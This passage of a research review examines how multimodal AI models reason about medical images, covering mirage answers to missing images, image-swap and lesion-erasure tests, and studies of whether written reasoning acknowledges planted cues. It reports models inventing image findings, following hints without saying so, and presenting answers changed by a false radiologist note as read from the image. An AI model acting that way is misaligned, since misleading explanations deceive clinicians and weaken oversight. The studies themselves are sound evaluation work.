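Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had two radiologists read five models' reasoning on 198 image questions. The models almost always named the right type of scan and the right body part. They identified the abnormality less often, from 68% of the time for Tencent's Yuanbao to 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 77%. GPT-5.2 gave the right location in 90% of cases, so in at least 13% it located the abnormality without identifying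 it correctly. Unlike an invented lesion, that kind of error could still help a radiologist who uses the explanation as a prompt to look again.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 27.2% that Jin and colleagues reported, because that figure covers only correct answers and their reviewers graded by different rules. The Japanese ratings do show a large improvement since GPT-4 Turbo, with big differences between developers. The models that Miki, Liu and their colleagues reviewed all came out in 2025, and stronger ones have been released since.

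Exam questions may also overstate a model's ability, since the text and the answer options narrow down what the image can show. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 difficult images without options. GPT-5 scored 30%, radiology trainees 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. Gemini 3 Pro later scored higher than the trainees on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. These scores cover only answers, but descriptions of such images probably contain more errors too.

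### Agreement between reviewers, and models as judges

An error rate means little if a second reviewer would have marked different errors. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Jin and colleagues had a second physician regrade 34 cases. Kappa was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for medical knowledge and only 0.47 for image descriptions, which is where most of the flaws were. For illustration, if two reviewers each find 27% of descriptions flawed, they will agree on 61% by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 means that they agree on 79%. They would then disagree about one description in five.

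In the same study, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. Each specialty had only one physician, so differences in subject matter could explain the correlation. If reviewer skill explains it instead, the less skilled physicians missed flaws and the published flaw rates are too low.

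Experts seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In Yao and colleagues' study, two experts judged single steps and reached a kappa of 0.82. Liu and colleagues' radiologists agreed on at least 97.5% of their yes-or-no judgements in a sample of 200 responses. For the five-point ratings of image descriptions in the 2025 Japanese exam, weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.65. Those ratings closely followed the ratings of the whole response, and Miki and colleagues concluded that the raters could not fully separate how well a model read the image from how well it reasoned about the text.

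Expert time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models as judges. GPT-5's agreement with the experts in Yao and colleagues' study ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, close to the experts' agreement with each other. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports similarly good results for a judge of medical reasoning, which had an average F1 score of 0.84 against experts. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct with the share of actual positives it found.) One of that judge's mistakes was to give credit for a tentative idea that the model under review later rejected.

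Checking statements against an image is harder, because the judge must also interpret the image. Uppaal and colleagues compared Claude 4 Sonnet with two human raters, both authors of the paper. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of perception steps in each explanation but 0.69 for the number of unsupported ones, falling to 0.56 on science questions. Because the comparison used counts, the judge and a human could agree that an explanation had one unsupported step while marking different sentences. Different judge models may also make the same mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same developer, reproduced Claude 4 Sonnet's verdicts on unsupported steps with an F1 score of 0.98. This suggests that the two models agree with each other more than either does with people, although an F1 score isn't directly comparable with a correlation.

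*OpenMedReason* (2026) compares texts instead. GPT-5-mini turns a reference explanation into a checklist of observations, medical facts and inferences. For each of these three categories $a$, the method multiplies the share of items that a new explanation mentions by the share of those that it states accurately, and then averages the results:

$$\mathrm{TraceScore}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{a}\mathrm{Presence}_a\cdot\mathrm{Correctness}_a.$$

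An explanation that mentions 80% of the observations and gets 90% of those right scores 0.72 for observations. The checklist limits this score because it contains only what the reference explanation covers. A correct observation that is not on the list gets no credit, and an invented lesion lowers the score only if it contradicts an item.

### True statements that may have had no effect

Even a reviewer who caught every false statement could not tell whether the true ones had produced the answer. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists may have given high ratings to lucky guesses based on the question. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations interpreted the image in 84% of its correct answers and 93% of its wrong ones. They were less cautious and saw this as a sign that the model consistently took the image into account, although mirage answers also interpret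 an image.

A sound explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. In an example from *MedProb* (2026), a model correctly explained that fluid looks bright and brain tissue darker on a certain type of MRI scan, then concluded "yes" when the answer was "no". A probe of the model's internal activations still recovered the correct answer. A reviewer reading the explanation could have marked the conclusion as wrong, but could not have known that the model had the information to get it right.

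In one case, Yang and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing the X-ray and asking again. GPT-4V had first diagnosed a pulmonary infarction, in which part of the lung dies for lack of blood, and cited a characteristic shadow on the X-ray. Without the X-ray, it diagnosed bacterial pneumonia instead. Its first answer therefore depended on the X-ray, though not necessarily on the shadow it cited.

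## Experiments that remove or change the image

A direct test of visual grounding keeps the question fixed and removes or changes the image. If a model gives the same answer and explanation without the image, the text was enough to produce both, so the explanation isn't evidence that the model used the image. But the model may still have used the image when it was there. A doctor who hears that a heavy smoker is coughing up blood may suspect lung cancer, then see a tumour on the X-ray and base the diagnosis on that. The doctor used the X-ray, even though the answer would have been the same without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model's output alone cannot show whether it used the image. To find out, researchers have to swap in an image that calls for a different answer or alter the part of the image that the correct answer depends on.

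### Describing images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. GPT-5 checked every reply for a mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The share of replies with neither, called the mirage rate, averaged more than 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

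When asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and mentioned its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and mentioned branching fibres. Either explanation would look normal to someone who read only that one.

The rates depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat applications produced fewer mirage answers than their developer interfaces, but this difference disappeared when the message included a note that it had one attachment. Something similar could happen in a hospital if software adds such a note and the image then fails to upload.

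Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing image, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, together outnumbered them. The prompt falsely stated that there was an attachment, and asking for a final diagnosis may suggest that there is something to find. The experiment therefore shows what could happen after a failed upload, not how often Gemini 3 Pro finds disease in real images of healthy people.

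Mirage answers are also common among smaller, openly available models. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten of them blank or wrong images and measured rates from 45% to 88%. Newer commercial models did much better in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), which replaced each of 183 medical images with a plain grey one. None of the nine models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, reported a lesion, and all of them asked for a better image. However, the instructions explicitly offered that response, which Phantom-0 does not, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the models.

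### What scores without images measure

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score of a model on a benchmark as

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%.$$

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, is therefore 71%. The four models tested (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) had average mirage scores between 70% and 80% over six benchmarks.

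These figures overstate how much of a model's performance comes from the text, because the score makes no allowance for lucky guesses. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time, which would already give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33%. If only accuracy above chance counts, its score falls from 71% to

$$\frac{43.8-20}{61.5-20}\approx 57\%.$$

The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random without images.

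Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but by their own figures this was not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA. The model answered 32% of the questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 percentage points.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is told to guess, though they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions that can be answered without the image.

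Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outperformed all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Asadi and colleagues found its explanations comparable to the reference ones, and sometimes indistinguishable from them. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison is a poor measure of their skill. But the result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA and write convincing explanations without being able to read X-rays.

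One remedy is to filter the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image, which left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. Many of the removed questions may still have needed the image, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, below chance. *MedQA-MM* (2026) also looks for clues inside the images, such as printed text or an implant that reveals the diagnosis. It calls the resulting benchmark "shortcut-mitigated" because some shortcuts probably remain.

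### Six stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on image quizzes from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They first removed the images, then repeated this with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. With the same 175 questions, they shuffled the answer options, and replaced wrong options with ones from other questions. Finally, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each change for four of the models.

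| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed, NEJM | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| Images removed, *JAMA* | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Images removed, 175 questions that need them | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| Options shuffled, no images | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
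| Four wrong options replaced, no images | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| Four wrong options replaced, with images | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
| Images swapped to fit another option | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

GPT-5's score fell by 13 percentage points on the *NEJM* questions when the images were removed, but by only 4 on the *JAMA* questions, so its *JAMA* score is weak evidence of how well it reads images. Three of these four models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing even on the 175 questions that needed the missing image. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned associations between questions and answers, or had memorized published quizzes. GPT-4o, the fourth model, scored low because it usually refused to answer, which is a better response than guessing when the image is missing.

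With the options shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly, a small effect. Replacing all the wrong options brought its accuracy without images down to chance, so the original options had apparently helped it guess. When Gu and colleagues replaced just one wrong option with "Unknown", models without images did not treat it as a way to abstain, and four of the five tested answered more questions correctly.

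The results with images are better evidence that the models use them. When all the wrong options came from other questions, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the images and 90.9% with them. The 70.9-point difference can only come from the images.

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy after the image swap as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. However, a model that ignored the new image would have kept its old answer and got almost every question wrong. GPT-5 got about half of them right, so it often changed its answer to fit the new image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

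When Gu and colleagues asked models for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions from the NEJM and a radiology set, accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini. They also read explanations by hand and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

### Using another patient's image

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) replaces each image with the most similar one available. This lowered the scores of four 7-billion-parameter models by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of this gap may arise even if the models use the images, because the most similar chest X-ray to a normal one is often also normal, so the correct answer stays the same.

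*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* uses two kinds of image swap to test whether a model relies on the finding in question. One replaces the X-ray with another patient's X-ray that has the same label for that finding. The other uses an X-ray with the opposite label. A model that relies on the finding should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap.

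MedGemma 1.5 changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label and 23.9% when the new X-ray had the same label, a difference of 29.6 points. The difference was 30.9 points for Gemma 4 and 22.7 points for Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-Med, an older medical model, answered "yes" whatever the image, and Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often after either swap. So three of the five multimodal models used the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap.

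Many of those unchanged answers may come from the difficulty of reading the X-rays, or from errors in their labels, rather than from reliance on the text. The study also tested a simple image classifier that receives no question text, and it changed only 59.5% of its correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label.

Blacking out part of an image tests whether a model's answers depend on that part. Gemma 4 changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the researchers covered the region that radiologists had marked, and 3.0% when they covered an equal area in a corner. Some of its answers thus depended on the marked region of the X-ray, although the black rectangle may also have affected answers by making the image look unusual.

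### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

Developers often check reliability by asking the same question in different words. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan found that nine models changed their answers to between 3% and 37% of reworded chest X-ray questions, and that some stayed consistent even without the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan's *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) then classed an answer as "dangerous" if it stayed the same both for every wording and without the image.

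The most extreme case was LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray model, on questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Rewording changed its answer to only 1.5% of questions, but 98.5% of its answers fell into the "dangerous" class. It was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 81% for always answering "yes".

However, the label "dangerous" is too broad. A model that read every X-ray perfectly, but answered "yes" whenever the image was missing, would have 81% of its PadChest answers labeled "dangerous". Removing the image also shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities, but rarely by enough to change its answer.

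Training for consistency seems to make the problem worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to give the same answer to reworded questions. On a balanced set of 98 questions, this cut the share with varying answers from 42.9% to 4.1% but raised the share of "dangerous" answers from 25.5% to 78.6%. Some of this rise follows from the definition, since an answer that varies with the wording can't count as "dangerous". But the share of all answers, consistent or not, that stayed the same without the image also rose, from 55% to 81%.

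### Misleading text and damaged images

In clinical use, a model usually receives an image together with some text, and the two may conflict. Buckley, Diao and colleagues studied this in *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Gurram and colleagues report that one model's accuracy on published case challenges fell from 84% to 28% when a misleading case description accompanied the image. This is stronger evidence about real use than a score without images, because the text lowered accuracy even though the model had the image. The drop is not an estimate of errors in practice, because doctors also take a patient's history into account and few referral notes are as misleading as a text written for an experiment.

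*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when the evidence no longer supports an answer. Its 300 cases come from four public datasets, and four radiologists supervised the work. It takes questions that need an image and adds a false premise, alters the wording or corrupts the key region of the image. It counts a fluent answer as a silent failure when the model should have refused. According to PulseAugur's *New MedVIGIL benchmark tests medical AI's trustworthiness*, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest composite score among the models, at 69.2, while a radiologist scored 83.3.

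Real images are more often poor in quality than missing. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that MedGemma had classified correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps, ending with an entirely black image. They looked for the first step at which MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always naming the most common class. At that step, MedGemma still gave a definite answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage, even though it could choose "I don't know". The threshold applies to a whole group of images, so some of those images may still have contained visible evidence for the answer.

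### Erasing the lesion

Gurram and colleagues ran the most precise of these experiments, on models from late 2026. They took 219 images with a lesion, from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and CT, and used software to fill the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{ESG}=\Pr(\text{denied}\mid\text{erased})-\Pr(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit}),$$

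where "denied" means that the model answered that the finding was absent or referred the case to someone else. The score is 0 if a model responds to both edits alike, and 1 if it denies every erased lesion and no intact one.

The nine models scored between 0.269 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 0.470 (Gemini 4 Argon). They still reported a finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images with the lesion erased. Ordinary accuracy would not have shown the differences between them. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had similar accuracy on images with a lesion (88.6% and 87.4%), but GPT-6 Astra reported a finding in 58.9% of the images with the lesion erased, compared with 41.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

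Some of these reports may have been right, because erasing a lesion doesn't always remove its effects on the surrounding tissue. Gurram and colleagues had a radiologist and a gastroenterologist check the images without knowing which had been edited, and they still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 they judged clear, the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time. Leftover traces therefore explain only part of the result, although 20 images is a small sample and only one specialist judged each type of image.

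The same models reported a finding less often on unedited images without a lesion, in 9.0% to 30.9% of cases. Gurram and colleagues also compared unedited frames with and without a polyp from the same colonoscopy videos. Claude Opus 5.5 denied that a polyp was present in 73.8% of the frames without one and 29.1% of the frames with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 68.0% and 35.9%. Both models clearly used the images, but they made many mistakes on both kinds of frame.

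### What happens to the explanations

Most of these experiments score only the answers. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, also examines the explanations, using real, blank and shuffled images from four medical benchmarks. Its "hallucinated visual reasoning rate" measures how often a response makes a claim about the image even though the answer stays the same when the image changes. The models made visual claims in 68–74% of responses, and this rate was 38–43%.

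The measure identifies explanations that cite the image for an answer that apparently didn't need it. It doesn't establish that the claims in them are false, although its name suggests this. For example, if a model correctly writes that it sees no fracture, and the shuffled image doesn't show one either, the answer should stay the same.

Explanations may depend on the image more than answers do. *OpenMedReason* reports that replacing the images with blank ones lowered the accuracy of five models by about 25%, while their TraceScore, which compares an explanation with a reference, fell by 30% to 51%. The score fell least for statements of medical knowledge, by 19% to 26%, and more for descriptions of the image and inferences from it, by 32% to 76%. Without the image, the models could still recall facts about a disease and sometimes pick the right answer, but much of what they wrote about the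 patient's image no longer matched the reference.

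## Experiments that plant hints or rewrite the reasoning

Experiments on the image show what an answer depends on, but most of them don't test whether the explanation mentions it. One way to test this is to plant a cue, measure how much it changes the answers, and check whether the explanations mention it. Another is to leave the image and question alone, rewrite the model's reasoning, and see whether the answer changes to match.

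### Cues that help or mislead

Balasubramanian and colleagues took 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture, such as a pillow and a desk, was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue pointing to the correct object and one with the same kind of cue pointing to the other. The text cues were a sentence giving someone's opinion of the answer, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right position of the objects.

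The effect of a cue is the accuracy gap, the difference between a model's accuracy with helpful cues and with misleading ones. If $n$ is the number of pairs, $a$ the number the model gets right only with the helpful cue, and $b$ the number it gets right only with the misleading cue, then

$$\text{accuracy gap}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{helpful}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}=\frac{a-b}{n}.$$

For example, if $a$ is 30 and $b$ is 5 out of 100 pairs, the gap is 25 percentage points. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Balasubramanian and colleagues used McNemar's test, which computes $(a-b)^2/(a+b)$. In this example the result is about 17.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. They analysed explanations only for cues that passed this test.

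They then looked at the pairs in which the model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, which suggests that the cue decided the answer. GPT-4.1 classified each explanation as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or never mentioning it. Only explanations that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

The results varied greatly with the models' training. Models without special training in reasoning, and those trained to imitate written examples of reasoning, almost never acknowledged that a cue had influenced them, however large its effect. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, acknowledged cues much more often and were less affected by them. These models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, differed from the others in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement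 learning caused the difference. For o4-mini, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgments.

Even the models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or an object's position. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems a reasonable basis for an answer. The researchers found a similar pattern with cues that nobody had planted. All the models acknowledged relying on the background at significant rates when asked whether a bird was a water bird or a land bird. Many mentioned a celebrity's gender when asked whether the celebrity had blond hair, but none acknowledged relying on it. A marker from a portable X-ray machine is more like gender than background, since no doctor would give it as a reason for diagnosing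 pneumonia.

Some explanations showed that a cue had influenced the answer, even though they didn't mention the cue. One described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue was misleading, so they could serve as a warning sign. However, they were less common with image cues.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes an experiment in which Moll and colleagues gave a model answering chest X-ray questions a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the X-ray. Here too, the text cues changed the model's explanations more than the image cues did.

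### Mentioning a cue and still following it

A model can mention a misleading cue and follow it anyway. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of coloured polygons. One question asked for the colour of an eight-sided polygon, which was purple. Marks in the image, a suggestion in the text, or both pointed to a wrong option such as red, without changing the polygon's colour. The analysis covered only scenes that the model had answered correctly without a cue. A "targeted error" means choosing the wrong option that the cue suggested, and a "silent failure" is a targeted error whose explanation mentions no cue.

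The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 50 scenes after the researchers added a misleading text cue to a misleading image cue.

| Result | Image cue only | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted errors | 44 | 49 |
| Targeted errors that mention a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Silent failures | 40 | 6 |
| Targeted errors that don't mention the image cue | 40 | 41 |

Someone who looked only at silent failures would conclude that the model had become much more reliable, although it was now wrong in 49 of 50 scenes. The reason is that the rate of silent failures combines two quantities:

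$$\text{silent failure rate}=\text{targeted error rate}\times\bigl(1-\text{share of those errors that mention a cue}\bigr).$$

With the image cue alone, the rate is $0.88\times(1-4/44)=0.80$. With both cues, it is $0.98\times(1-43/49)=0.12$. The rate fell because the model mentioned a cue in far more of its errors, not because it followed the cues less often.

The model's explanations also didn't mention the image cue more often. Of the explanations for the 49 errors with both cues, 41 left out the image cue, one more than before, and 35 of those mentioned only the text cue. The explanations don't show whether Qwen2.5-VL failed to recognize the marks as a hint or recognized them without saying so.

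Two of the other three models also made more targeted errors and fewer silent failures on polygons after the text was added. On photographs with recoloured objects, targeted errors and silent failures both rose for all four models. Adding text makes the suggestion stronger as well as easier to mention, so the experiment can't show that acknowledging a cue itself makes a model more likely to follow it. But it does show that models can acknowledge a cue more often while also following it more often.

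Asking for disclosure had a similar effect. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-VL to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent failures on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, while targeted errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, targeted errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same request. An acknowledgment can still help a radiologist, who may recognize that the referral note it mentions is wrong, but it doesn't mean that the model allowed for an error in the note.

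Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran smaller tests on commercial models. GPT-6 Luna chose the suggested wrong answer to 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned a cue when it did. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the suggested wrong answer to 20 of 42 polygon questions, and mentioned a cue each time. The two models can't be ranked on these results because their tasks were different, but the results show that recent systems still follow cues, both with and without mentioning them.

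### Does a missing mention prove unfaithfulness?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They recommend testing whether it is faithful before relying on it, while still using it to communicate with users and monitor models. Zaman and Srivastava agree that such tests are needed but object to treating a model's failure to mention a hint as proof that its reasoning is unfaithful.

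To test this objection, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 explanations for each text question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention the cue. When the cue was a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations. When the cue was hidden in metadata or consisted of black squares next to the suggested answers, the chance hardly grew with more explanations for any of the three smaller models. They conclude that many explanations omit the professor's hint because they are incomplete, but may omit the other cues for a deeper reason.

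The result with 16 explanations is less reassuring for someone who reads only one. If each explanation independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%.$$

A doctor who read a single explanation would still miss the cue nine times out of ten.

These studies also depend on another model to judge whether an explanation mentions a cue. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, the judge agreed with manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Overall agreement could be high because mentions were rare. When Zaman and Srivastava excluded every explanation containing words from the hint, their other faithfulness tests gave similar results. Rahimiakbar and colleagues' judge did much better, matching the final human labels in 54 of 55 cases for image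 cues and all 58 for text cues.

### False findings in a radiology workflow

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, ran a small test closer to clinical use. They gave Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public collection of clinicians' questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool the model could call or from a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

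| Model | Initially right | Gave up the answer, false finding from tool | Gave up the answer, false finding from radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Three of the four models were much more likely to accept the false finding when it came from a radiologist's statement than when it came from a tool. Roy and colleagues had predicted no difference, but they don't attribute the result to the radiologist's authority alone, because the statement arrived as ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool returned structured data, and only if the model called it. Claude Sonnet 5 called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases, so it never saw the tool's false finding in the other seven. It gave up its answer in 20% of all 15 cases, but in 37.5% of the eight in which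 it called the tool.

A model can sensibly change its answer when a radiologist disagrees, since radiologists are often better at reading images, but the explanations given with the changed answers are harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 5, itself one of the four models tested, labelled the explanations that accompanied wrongly revised answers, grouped by model and condition. In ten of the 11 groups, no explanation recorded a disagreement with the false finding, and in the remaining group two of 13 did. Most explanations cited the image as the reason for the new, wrong answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as having their normal dome shape. After the radiologist's false statement, it reported that the dome shape was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist".

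That explanation mentions the radiologist, so a check for acknowledgment could count it as a success. But it presents the radiologist as confirming something visible in the image, when the model had described the opposite before reading the radiologist's statement. A doctor who saw only the final explanation would think two independent readings agreed. A single model assigned the labels, and no human checked them. Twenty questions are also too few to estimate rates reliably.

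Telling the models to verify the tool's finding against the image reduced the number of abandoned answers for three of the four, but not by a statistically significant amount. When models still made wrong revisions, their explanations always cited the image and never mentioned a conflict.

### Changing one word of the reasoning

Researchers plant cues to test what an explanation leaves out. To find out whether the reasoning causes the answer, Bhowal and Mahanta developed CoT-Mediate, which changes one clinical detail in a medical model's own reasoning. They applied it to LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on questions from VQA-RAD.

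Suppose a model sees a chest X-ray with the question "Is the consolidation on the left?" It writes that there is consolidation in the left lower lobe and answers "yes". GPT-4o-mini then changes "left" to "right" in the reasoning and leaves the rest alone. It also gives the implied answer, "no", which is what a reader would answer from the edited text without seeing the image.

The edit is scored only if it implies a different answer from the model's baseline answer. If the question had been "Is there any consolidation?", moving the consolidation to the other lung would still imply "yes", so an unchanged answer would not show whether the model relied on the reasoning. The baseline is the answer the model gives when it receives its own unedited reasoning, because supplying any text can affect the answer.

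GPT-4o-mini also writes a paraphrase that keeps every clinical fact, such as "The left lower lobe shows consolidation." If the paraphrase changed the answer as often as the edit did, the model would be reacting to the new wording rather than to the change of side.

The model then receives the original X-ray with the edited reasoning. If it answers "no", it has followed the edit. If it still answers "yes", its answer is "decoupled" from the reasoning. The score is

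$$\mathrm{MFS}=\frac{\text{eligible cases in which the model gives the implied answer}}{\text{all eligible cases}}.$$

The Mediation Faithfulness Score (MFS) counts a changed answer only if it is the implied answer, which makes it stricter than counting any change. On a yes-or-no question, however, a changed answer is nearly always the implied one.

### Where the edited text appears

Bhowal and Mahanta inserted each edit in two ways. In one, the prompt labeled the edited text "Evidence" and told the model to base its answer only on that text. In the other, they put the edited text where the model's own reasoning would be and had the model write only the answer. LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited text in 33.3% of eligible cases when the text appeared as evidence and 73.5% when it appeared as the model's own reasoning. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Paraphrases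 changed at most 3.3% of answers with either method, so new wording can't explain these results.

The same LLaVA-Med model's answers therefore seem mostly independent of its reasoning or mostly guided by it, depending on where the text appears. The second method is closer to how a model normally uses its reasoning. The first mainly tests whether the model's answer follows a statement supplied by someone else. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that scores from the evidence method are a lower bound, but this doesn't hold for every kind of edit. MedGemma followed changes of location, diagnosis and severity slightly less often when they appeared in its own reasoning, although these groups were small.

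Bhowal and Mahanta measured deference by removing the instruction to use only the evidence and varying the label on the edited text. The table shows the percentage of eligible answers that changed.

| Label on the same text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3 | 42.5 |

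MedGemma changed its answer slightly less often for a student than for a senior radiologist, while LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference. Removing the instruction had reduced how often MedGemma changed its answer by 9 percentage points, about a sixth of the total, but had no significant effect on LLaVA-Med. A radiologist's note had no more influence on either model than text labelled simply "Evidence". This makes it more plausible that the large difference in Roy and colleagues' test came partly from how the finding was delivered, though that test used other models.

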